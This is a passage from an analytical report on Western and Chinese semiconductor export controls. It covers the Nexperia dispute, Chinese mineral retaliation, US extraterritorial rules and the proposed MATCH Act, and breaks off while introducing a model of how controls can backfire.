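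The Dutch objection to American authority over their exports seems to be a real concern about sovereignty, even though it also protects ASML's profits. If profits were the only concern, the Dutch would probably reject tighter controls no matter who wrote them. But they wrote the 2023 rule themselves and have since extended it. They did this partly because Washington asked, but they chose the wording and kept control of licensing decisions.

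The way Washington asks also matters. If the request is private, as it was for the unpublished arrangement of 2023, an allied minister can present the resulting rule as a national decision that does not target any particular country. An American statute removes that option because it makes the US demand public. Congress sees a public law as a way to make allies keep their promises, but for allied ministers the publicity is itself a drawback.

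Since 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments have both controlled items that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not list, so CSIS goes too far when it explains allied resistance by saying they cannot. Its political explanation is more convincing. American tariffs on Europe, President Trump's remarks about Japan and his threats to invade territory belonging to a NATO ally have made voters less willing to support what looks like obedience to Washington. European governments also worry that the United States might punish a refusal by raising tariffs or withholding weapons and intelligence. That fear may push them to comply, but it gives them little reason to trust the United States with more power over their companies.

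### Nexperia before the crisis

The best-documented case of Chinese retaliation against a European ally involves Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands with about 14,000 employees. It makes cheap chips, such as transistors and other basic parts for car lighting, airbags and power systems. The Chinese technology group Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and Wingtech's owner, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

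*Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, explains that Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sends them to Asia. Workers in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, package them and test them. More than 70 per cent of the chips pass through China, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026). The European factories can't supply most customers without the Chinese ones, and the Chinese factories need European wafers.

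From 2023, Nexperia's Dutch and European managers worked with the economics ministry on plans to make the company less dependent on China. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang rejected the plans as "unacceptable". Court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) show that he dismissed several managers and ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of them. The judges said this "bordered on recklessness".

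In December 2024 Washington put Nexperia's parent, Wingtech, on the Entity List, accusing it of helping the Chinese government acquire sensitive chip technology. Nexperia could at first keep buying American goods because the restrictions did not apply to unlisted subsidiaries. But on 12 June 2025 American officials told their Dutch counterparts that it was "problematic" for Nexperia's Chinese owner to remain its chief executive. They said he would almost certainly have to be replaced if the company wanted an exemption from the planned extension of the restrictions to subsidiaries.

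### The affiliates rule and the Dutch order

At the end of September 2025 the United States adopted the affiliates rule, which it has since suspended. The rule extended the licence requirements for companies on the Entity List to any company in which they owned 50 per cent or more. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent explains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It covered Nexperia, a wholly owned subsidiary of Wingtech, although Nexperia told customers that it had a 60-day grace period and expected to find a solution.

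On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or remove its production from Europe (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Many reports called this a seizure, but Karremans insisted that the state had taken on only a supervisory role, and ordinary production could continue. He told parliament that Zhang had been moving money, equipment and know-how to a company of his own and planned to close or shrink the European sites afterwards.

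A day later, some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes inside companies, to investigate. The judges suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote. They also placed all but one of the shares under an administrator, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer control it.

China responded on 4 October by requiring licences to export certain finished components and sub-assemblies that Nexperia made in China. Slow, uncertain licensing soon left customers short of chips. Volkswagen and Volvo warned that they might have to stop production. Honda shut a factory in Mexico that builds its HR-V, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). Carmakers can't quickly replace even a part that costs a few cents, because they must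 first test and certify any substitute.

The United States and China then reached a wider trade truce, in which Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and Beijing suspended its newest rare-earth controls. Although the Netherlands had been talking to both governments, it was Washington and Beijing that announced, on 1 November, that the Dutch company Nexperia's exports from China would resume. On 19 November, after China had begun to approve exports, Karremans suspended his order and called the suspension a constructive step.

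### Did American pressure cause the Dutch intervention?

Karremans told MPs that no other country had put pressure on him. This is hard to accept fully, because he acted within a day or so of the affiliates rule. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) also confirms that the government was seeking an exemption from that rule for Nexperia. Tan says the Americans presented the rule almost as a ransom note for Zhang's removal.

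But Zhang's own conduct gave the Dutch a reason to act. The evidence comes from the company's managers as well as the government, and judges who were not reviewing the minister's order found that evidence sufficient to suspend him. In February 2026, they ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. They said the minister's order had played no part in their decision, so their ruling doesn't show that the minister was right to intervene.

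One of the court's findings connects the two explanations. It saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy, without consulting colleagues, "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". If so, the American rule may have led Zhang to move assets out of Nexperia's reach, which may in turn have led Karremans to act. American policy would then have helped start the Dutch crisis, even though Karremans could truthfully deny that Washington had told him what to do.

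Some Dutch politicians thought Karremans had handled the intervention badly. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, an MP from the small pro-European party Volt accepted that the government had to intervene but compared Karremans to a driver who had accelerated without updating the navigation. The MP asked whether he had foreseen China's response, and why parliament had heard about the case only on 14 October, ten days after the Chinese measure.

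The fight over Nexperia has outlasted the diplomatic crisis. The Enterprise Chamber found that the company's Chinese divisions had split from the rest, severely disrupting production. Nexperia accuses Wingtech of building a separate supply chain in China and is claiming $2 billion. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, from Nexperia companies and managers, according to EFE's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda* (2026). Wingtech also says that the court-appointed administrators proposed to leave it in control of the Chinese business while outside investors took a majority of everything else, a plan it called an expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the administrators deny planning to divide the company but will look for investors.

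Dutch and Chinese courts now issue orders that contradict each other. In early November 2026 a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares or transferring patents. About a week later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. Other European governments can see that such a dispute may last long after the minister who started it has backed down.

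### Whether Washington keeps to its own rules

The affiliates rule is also the best evidence for the complaint that the United States changes course without its allies. Washington imposed the rule in September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later in exchange for rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns companies that the bureau can reinstate the rule without further notice.

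A European company that cut ties with a Chinese-owned supplier in October 2025 to comply with the rule would have found in November that it no longer needed to, while a company that ignored the rule would have lost nothing. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to wait and see whether a new US control survives the next trade negotiation.

Tan applies the same argument to Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make that chip, and the Dutch had given up selling those machines to China. Tan argues that the allies' sacrifice looks one-sided if the United States then sells China the resulting chips. The complaint is fair politically but weaker strategically, because a government may reasonably sell finished chips while withholding the machines that would let China make its own. But Washington would have to persuade the Dutch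 that this was its strategy, and that it was not simply protecting Nvidia's sales while limiting ASML's.

The Trump administration has tightened some rules as well as loosening others. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and began requiring licences for such chips in five more countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tightening without warning is about as awkward as loosening for an ally trying to match American policy. Allies may also struggle to find American officials to ask about policy. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier arrangements and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

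The allies make similar bargains. Karremans suspended his Nexperia order when China allowed chip exports to resume, much as Washington suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for rare earths. He could do so without disrupting a coalition because he had not asked any other government to copy the order.

### China's minerals and its own export control law

China has built a system of export controls that resembles the American one. Its Export Control Law, in effect since December 2020, lets officials require licences for listed goods, restrict named foreign users and punish foreigners who break the rules. Article 48 allows China to respond in kind when another country "abuses" export controls against it. A 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets the government punish those who help carry them out, so a European company that obeys an American order may face penalties in China. In April 2026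 China added regulations on supply-chain security that combine these powers in a single framework, according to CSIS.

Minerals have been China's most effective source of leverage. Gallium and germanium go into chips and optical equipment, and rare earths, most of which China also refines, go into magnets for cars, missiles and lithography machines. The table lists the main measures and what most likely prompted each one. Beijing usually cites national security or ordinary trade law, so the last column is based on timing and on what Chinese officials were protesting about.

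| Date | Chinese measure | Probable occasion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports to all countries | American chip controls, and Dutch ones published days earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The American chip rules of the day before |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs |
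| 4 October 2025 | Licences for certain exports by Nexperia's Chinese sites | The Dutch order |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules, later suspended | The affiliates rule and other American measures |
| June 2026 | 40 Japanese organisations on control and watch lists | Japan's position on Taiwan |
| September 2026 | Deposits on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical | Japan's position on Taiwan, though officially dumping |

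China's rules of 9 October 2025 went furthest. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. China would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips and chipmaking equipment case by case. In effect, it was claiming the same power over foreign goods that the United States claims through the foreign direct product rule, which some European governments had complained about.

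These measures did not stop the Netherlands and Japan from adding controls in 2024 and 2025. Only the United States clearly gave way, suspending its affiliates rule to get rare earth shipments moving. Threats may also have prevented some controls, but nobody can count those. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it restricted chip tools further. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan extended its list afterwards, though perhaps by less than it would have without the warning.

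There is also less evidence than one might expect that China punishes individual allies for restricting chip tools. The licences it required for mineral exports in 2023 applied to every country. The Dutch had restricted ASML's machines for two years before China singled out a Dutch company, Nexperia, and China acted then because the Dutch government had intervened in the firm, which is Chinese-owned. Tighter limits on machines might provoke a stronger response, but the Nexperia dispute doesn't show that they would.

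Criticising China's measure against Nexperia, Karremans wrote that the Netherlands and its European partners regard export controls as a tool against the spread of weapons and believe governments should use such controls as precisely as possible and only on clear security grounds. A Dutch minister could make the same argument to Washington about controls that aim to hold back a whole industry.

### Japan in 2026

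Japan's worst dispute with China in 2026 began over Taiwan rather than chips. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's armed forces could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China demanded that she take back the remark and began to restrict trade. By June 2026 it had placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, citing national security (Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*).

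In September China turned to a chipmaking material, requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to lay down thin films, to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2 per cent. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that the measure is provisional while Chinese officials investigate whether Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu sold the gas too cheaply. Since Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, Chinese chip factories will probably bear part of the cost.

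The timing of the investigation suggests a motive other than dumping, though it may find some real dumping. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* describes the deposits as apparently part of a campaign that followed Takaichi's remarks. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has urged China to drop its controls on dual-use exports, saying rules "targeting only Japan" go against international trade practice. Japan can make that objection more comfortably because its own chip rules name no country.

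Most of China's 2026 measures against Japan should not be counted as consequences of Japan's restrictions on chip tools, because China would still object to what Takaichi said about Taiwan if Tokyo lifted those restrictions. The measures could still influence Japan's next decision on chips. Japanese officials who want tighter controls can argue that restraint has not protected the country from Chinese pressure. Their opponents can answer that China still supplies minerals that Japanese carmakers need and has not yet used all the pressure it could.

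## Applying one state's controls to allied companies

The United States can also try to keep a Dutch or Japanese machine out of China by claiming that American law covers it. Since December 2024 it has made this claim about many foreign chipmaking tools, but it exempts companies that ship from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. The MATCH Act would make that exemption conditional by giving allied governments a few months to match American controls. The American rules would then apply directly to the companies of any ally that had not done so.

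Export controls are extraterritorial when one state applies them to goods that companies in other states make and sell. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company has obligations under the American rules only if its item or activity is "subject to" them. A machine that ASML makes in Veldhoven or Tokyo Electron makes in Japan can be subject to them if it contains American parts or was made using American technology.

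### The threshold for American content

Under the older test, the exporter adds up the value of the American parts that would need a licence if they went to the same destination on their own, then divides the total by the price of the machine. If the share is above a threshold, the whole machine falls under American law. The threshold is 25 per cent for most commercial goods going to China, but it can be lower for sensitive parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015) set it at zero for American content in some military categories if the product is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

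The EUV machine that ASML wanted to sell to China in 2019 was below the threshold, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the American political newsletter Amuse on X. Washington could not block the sale itself, so it had to persuade the Dutch government to do so.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the threshold for American content in ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. Any controlled American content now made them subject to American export controls, unless the exporting country had put the machines on its own control list. Japan had done so in July 2023, according to a footnote in the bureau's *De minimis U.S. content* (2025). The Netherlands had listed only the newer machines, so ASML needed American licences for the older ones. The Dutch government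 listed those too in September 2024, and ASML told shareholders that the Netherlands would take over licensing from the United States.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can apply to a machine that contains no American parts. In its simplest form, it covers what a foreign factory makes directly from American technology or software, such as a tool built to an American design. It also covers the output of a factory whose essential equipment was made with American technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign foundries made with American tools.

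The December 2024 extension to chipmaking equipment also brings a listed tool under American law if it merely contains something made in a factory that uses American-developed equipment. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses an etching machine developed by an American company to make a simple control chip, and a Dutch company puts that chip in a lithography machine. The lithography machine then falls under American law, although the chip may have cost a few dollars and the Dutch company may never have dealt with an American one.

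The Bureau of Industry and Security found American tools so widespread in chip factories that it presumes every chip was made with at least one. A listed machine that contains a chip therefore raises what the bureau calls a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before shipping. In theory, a company could show that all its chips came from a factory without American tools, but such a factory would be hard to find. The bureau also cut the threshold for American content to zero for listed tools that contain an American chip.

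The extension consists of two rules. The first covers certain highly advanced tools going anywhere in China. The second covers a wider range of tools, including some less advanced ones, but only when they go to Chinese companies specially marked on the Entity List because they make or could help make advanced chips.

### Which countries are exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 exempt countries, including Japan, Britain and most of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel or Singapore. The bureau explained that the exempt governments belong to the export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the most important tools. South Korea also belongs to the regimes, so membership alone cannot have been enough. For the most advanced tools, exporters in an unlisted country can also avoid the licence requirement if their government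 adopts equivalent controls.

The exemption removes only the need for an American licence for those tools. They remain under American jurisdiction, so the US government could end a country's exemption by removing that country from the list, without needing a new legal argument.

The United States is not on its own list of exempt countries, so an American toolmaker that ships from a factory in Malaysia to one of the marked Chinese companies needs a licence. This closes part of the route that American companies had used to avoid controls on exports from American soil. But the bureau reviews such applications case by case when a foreign tool outside the licence requirement does the same job. It seems to have accepted that refusing an American company achieves little if an exempt Japanese one can take the order.

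### One machine through the test

Take an ASML NXT:2000i, one of the newer immersion machines, on its way from Veldhoven to a chip factory in Shanghai. Suppose it costs $70 million and contains $7 million of controlled American parts. (Both figures are invented.)

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the machine come from the United States? | No | Not yet under American law |
| Do controlled American parts exceed 25 per cent of the price? | No, they make up 10 per cent | Not yet under American law |
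| Does it contain a chip that presumably came from American tools? | Yes, many | Under American law |
| Is the exporter in an exempt country? | Yes, the Netherlands | No American licence needed |
| Does European law require a licence? | Yes | Dutch officials decide |

If a South Korean company built the same machine, the first three answers could be identical, but the company would need an American licence. ASML's exemption from American licensing therefore depends on a list that American officials can change.

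### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Both had sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same structure as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered later that month. The two texts differ in details that matter to allies.

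Each combines a control on machines with a control on factories. The control on machines would apply to all of China. In the Senate text, it covers everything that already needs a licence, all immersion DUV machines, and several deposition and etching tools. Officials would add any tool for which China has no adequate substitute. A Chinese tool would count as adequate only if chipmakers elsewhere were as willing to use it as the market leader's, and if China and other hostile countries could make enough to meet 75 per cent of their own demand.

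Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped cryogenic etching tools from the countrywide prohibition, leaving only DUV lithography equipment. The House committee text is broader. It covers immersion lithography machines, regardless of overlay error, and every tool in two existing entries of the American control list, which include advanced deposition and etching equipment.

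The control on factories would cover almost any product, even an ordinary pump, if it contained controlled American parts or a chip presumably made with American tools. Both texts include Chinese-owned advanced chip factories, Chinese toolmakers, and factories of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. For those three companies, the House text covers only factories that American rules already restrict. The Senate text also names Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and adds any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with a restricted one. That definition doesn't require the partner to be Chinese, so the restrictions might apply to the factories of a European company that does research with Huawei.

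Tom's Hardware notes that a new subsidiary of a named company would be covered automatically, whereas officials now have to assess each one. For the named companies, the Senate text would restore part of the suspended affiliates rule by statute. Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, from the countrywide control. A factory that Samsung built there later would not be exempt.

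| | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for officials to identify equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls on an ally | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm security | Officials do not certify that all allies have matched the controls |
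| Servicing in restricted factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Under the bill, an ally's controls could differ in wording from the American rules if they had "the same practical effect". The test covers licensing policy as well as the list of machines, so the Dutch could keep their case-by-case reviews only if those reviews nearly always ended in refusal. An exempt government currently needs the authority to control tools, and the bill would also require it to use that authority as Washington does.

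If an ally failed the test, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its companies. It could claim jurisdiction over the finished machines or forbid the use of American components in machines for China. The House text also allows the department to remove existing exemptions. The department would then write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers, explaining their obligations and the penalties for violations. If the ally later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift the American ones, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

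The House text gives allies more time but leaves the administration less choice. Under the Senate text, officials who wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could decline to certify that diplomacy was exhausted, although the text requires them to certify it. Under the House text, the controls follow automatically unless officials vouch for every ally. The House text also bars officials from using the extension in ways that would "harm the technology leadership" of American companies compared with allied ones. That clause gives some support to the complaint by ASML's chief executive that American pressure is increasingly economic.

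### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees publicly called for this. Two weeks later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

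Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he gave it on 3 December. The next day Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the defence bill. Congress had not yet released the bill's final text or passed it.

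Eastland also reports a concession to the toolmakers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban. That resembles the House committee text, which is unclear about how officials should decide on applications. One provision requires a licence for servicing and sets no policy of denial. Another, immediately after a clause about the presumption of denial, requires officials to certify each year that they review such applications "under the same standard". If the final text keeps both provisions, the concession could be small.

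It is also unclear which deadline survived. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives allies eight months, which matches the House's 240 days, while other reports give 150 days. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December, the shorter deadline would fall around the end of May 2027 and the longer one around the end of August.

### How much the allied gap matters

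The case for compelling allies holds only if all four of these claims are true: the gap between American and allied controls matters, persuasion has failed to close it, applying American jurisdiction to allied companies would be effective, and the benefits would exceed the damage to alliances.

Sponsors can cite large sales as evidence for the first. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025), on the House committee investigation, reports that 70 per cent of the advanced immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also calls the difference in servicing rules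 a major gap.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, responds that suitable rules and agreements already exist. UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов назвал законопроект США о чипах крайне неосторожным*, a Russian-language summary of his comments to Politico, reports that he called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary. Industry critics add that most DUV machines are used to make ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new machines. Hindustan Times also cites industry insiders who say that only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips SMIC makes on these machines are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

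That low yield helps the critics' case less than they might think. A factory with half the normal yield must process twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips, so it needs more machines and servicing. If the Chinese government will pay for the waste, the number of machines may be the limit on output. Sponsors also distrust the distinction between ordinary and advanced factories. Baumgartner says Chinese companies use front companies and third countries to get around the current rules, and the machine that prints a car chip can also print part of an AI processor.

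So the gap matters at factories that make advanced chips. The evidence for barring all immersion machines from all Chinese-owned factories is much weaker, because such a broad control would also reduce the supply of chips that nobody considers a military danger.

### Whether persuasion has failed

FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, describes the bill as closing a gap between American and allied controls. According to ChinaTalk, Washington used to impose controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but Congress now thinks they have had enough time. Both countries have adopted controls on many machines, but four years after the first American rules, they still have nothing comparable to the American restrictions on servicing.

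Opponents of the bill cite two successes of negotiation. The Dutch blocked the EUV sale after American officials showed them intelligence, and in 2024 they took over licensing of the older immersion machines. The newsletter Amuse on X argues that current law suits such negotiation better because it directs the president to seek matching allied controls "to the extent possible". The MATCH Act would fix in advance what an ally must concede and by when, and the newsletter argues that taking these choices away from the president would not strengthen him as a negotiator. Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the newsletter argued that the president should be free to hear his offer.

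The 2024 example supports the sponsors at least as well. The United States had already claimed jurisdiction over the machines by removing the content threshold, and had offered to drop that claim if the Dutch adopted their own control. The Dutch then adopted one. They may have had other reasons, such as the Chinese buying spree, but the MATCH Act would repeat much the same sequence on a larger scale.

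Limiting a negotiator's choices can also help by making a threat more believable. Amuse on X counts the suspension of the affiliates rule as a useful bargain, but such reversals encourage allies to wait out American rules. A statute would remove that incentive, but it would also stop the president from accepting a good offer that fell slightly short, such as a Dutch ban on servicing advanced factories without a wider ban on new machines.

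The sponsors' claim is weakest on recent history. ChinaTalk points out that Washington has not substantially updated its own equipment controls since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered loosening some controls. Allies can hardly have rejected a sustained diplomatic campaign if Washington did not conduct one. The bill would partly correct this by ordering officials to start talks at once. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". The sponsors seem to regard the threat as a way to get serious negotiations, though allies may see little difference between negotiating under threat of this penalty and being given an order.

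### Whether American jurisdiction would bite

Allied toolmakers would find it hard to escape American rules by redesigning their products. Even a company that replaced its American pumps would struggle to replace every chip made in a factory with American equipment. ASML also makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. The House text lists such light sources among the components that officials should examine, along with radio-frequency generators, optics and lasers. If Washington banned the San Diego light sources from machines for China, ASML would have to comply or find another source for a part that took decades to develop.

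European officials object to the effect of such rules and also question whether the United States has the right to make them. Jetten called unilateral and extraterritorial measures unacceptable, and French President Emmanuel Macron described the American approach as coercion, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on controls rather than impose them.

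In international law, a state's power to make rules normally depends on its territory or its nationals. A Dutch company selling a Dutch machine from the Netherlands is neither American nor on American territory. The United States instead bases its claim on technology, arguing that anyone who benefits from American tools must accept American conditions on what they produce. This claim is easiest to defend when a foreign company has signed a licence for an American design and knows the conditions. It is much harder to defend when the only connection is a control chip that a Taiwanese foundry made on an American machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that its rules "simply recognize" that tools it already restricts when American companies make them should face the same control when foreign companies make them with American technology. This explains why Washington wants the power,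 but a European lawyer could accept the reasoning and still deny that international law gives the United States that power.

European governments raised this objection during the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, when the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. A court in The Hague also ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment despite the American ban. A government that accepts the American theory will also find it awkward to reject similar Chinese claims, such as those in the suspended rare-earth rules.

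A legal objection may not protect ASML in practice. The company needs American components and has staff and property in the United States, where the government can impose penalties whatever a Dutch court decides. American courts offer little help, because the House text keeps a provision that shields export control decisions from most ordinary challenges to regulations.

China also threatens to penalise companies that carry out foreign sanctions, so the United States could punish ASML for servicing a machine and China could punish it for refusing. A licence requirement instead of a ban might ease this conflict if Washington approved some of the work.

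American power over ASML also has limits. Cutting off all American components, the most extreme threat, would deprive Intel, Samsung and TSMC of machines they need for their factories in the United States. Washington can credibly restrict what goes into machines for China, but to enforce that, it needs to know where machines and spare parts go after they leave Veldhoven. Dutch customs officers are better placed to find out than American ones.

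### Whether the benefits exceed the damage to alliances

The cost to companies is easier to estimate than the benefit to security. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Tokyo Electron's and Applied Materials'. Estimates of ASML's loss from the servicing ban usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk if new machines are included. ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf could suffer too. Toolmakers also use these sales to fund research. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief expects the restrictions to speed up Chinese development of competing machines.

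Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and helped to introduce the bill, replies that ASML will lose this market anyway. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually "push ASML and others out of the market". If he is right, ASML would be giving up some years of sales rather than a permanent market. But those sales could pay for a lot of research, and he does not say how many years they would last.

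The damage to alliances is even harder to measure. The United States wants Dutch and Japanese help with enforcement and intelligence, and with future technologies that no current list covers. Officials who feel coerced may do no more than the rules require. But the Dutch and Japanese governments have accepted a good deal of American pressure since 2019 without withdrawing from the effort. Sponsors can also argue that unequal rules damage the coalition too, because American toolmakers resent them.

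The longer the threat took to work, the more time Chinese companies would have to stockpile equipment. The House deadline with its extension is 300 days, about as long as the gap between the American rules of October 2022 and the Japanese ones of July 2023, when Chinese companies stocked up. Under both texts, officials must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they grant an extension, but only allied governments can withhold licences for allied machines during the first 150 or 240 days. If those governments resent the bill enough to allow the sales, Chinese factories could have many more machines by the time matching controls begin than they have now.

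## Whether controls on chipmaking equipment backfire

ASML's finance chief expects tighter restrictions to speed up Chinese development of competing machines. If he is right, the allies could give up sales and still see China make advanced chips sooner than it would have without controls. Critics call this a backfire, but they often use the same word for weaker results. For example, the bne IntelliNews headline *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) refers to the New York Fed study of American suppliers, which Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) have since revised and retitled *Securing Technological Leadership?* The study mainly measures what controls cost American companies, losses it calls "collateral damage".

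### Backfire, cost, leakage and delay

A control backfires if it leaves the controlling states further from their goal than they would have been without it. Suppose the goal is to limit China's output of advanced chips. In the table, 100 stands for what China would have made that year without any control, and the other numbers are invented.

| What happens | Output in 2028 | Output in 2032 | Backfire? |
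|---|---|---|---|
| The control works, but toolmakers lose sales | 40 | 40 | No, the lost sales are a cost |
| China gets most of the tools anyway | 90 | 90 | No, the control leaks |
| China catches up after some years | 40 | 100 | No, the control causes a delay |
| China catches up and then does better than it would have | 40 | 130 | Yes, if 2032 matters more than 2028 |

A control can therefore work for several years and backfire later, so any claim that it has backfired should specify a date and the aim it is judged against. A Chinese toolmaker that grows by equipping factories for washing-machine chips does no harm to Washington's military aim of 2022, but its growth is a failure under the wider aim of 2024, which was to impair China's domestic chip industry.

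To show that the controls backfired, a researcher would have to estimate what China can do under the controls and what it could have done by the same date without them. Since the United States also wants to stay ahead, the estimate should include any effect on American and allied technology. Nobody can observe the world without controls, and comparing China before and after 2022 is a poor substitute because the Chinese government was already trying to become self-sufficient.

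Some of China's progress in chipmaking since 2022 would have happened without the export controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan set a target for domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of the chips the country uses by 2025. A state investment fund, the Big Fund, put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second, which began in 2019. These figures come from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

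But the controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to help local equipment suppliers improve, which subsidies had not done. A chipmaker that could buy freely from Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron had little reason to risk its output on an untested local machine until it feared losing those suppliers.

### Kyungtae Park's model

Kyungtae Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, worked out how a control could backfire even if every company at home obeys it. (He is a political scientist at Seoul National University, and not the Sojun Park who argues for compensating allies.)

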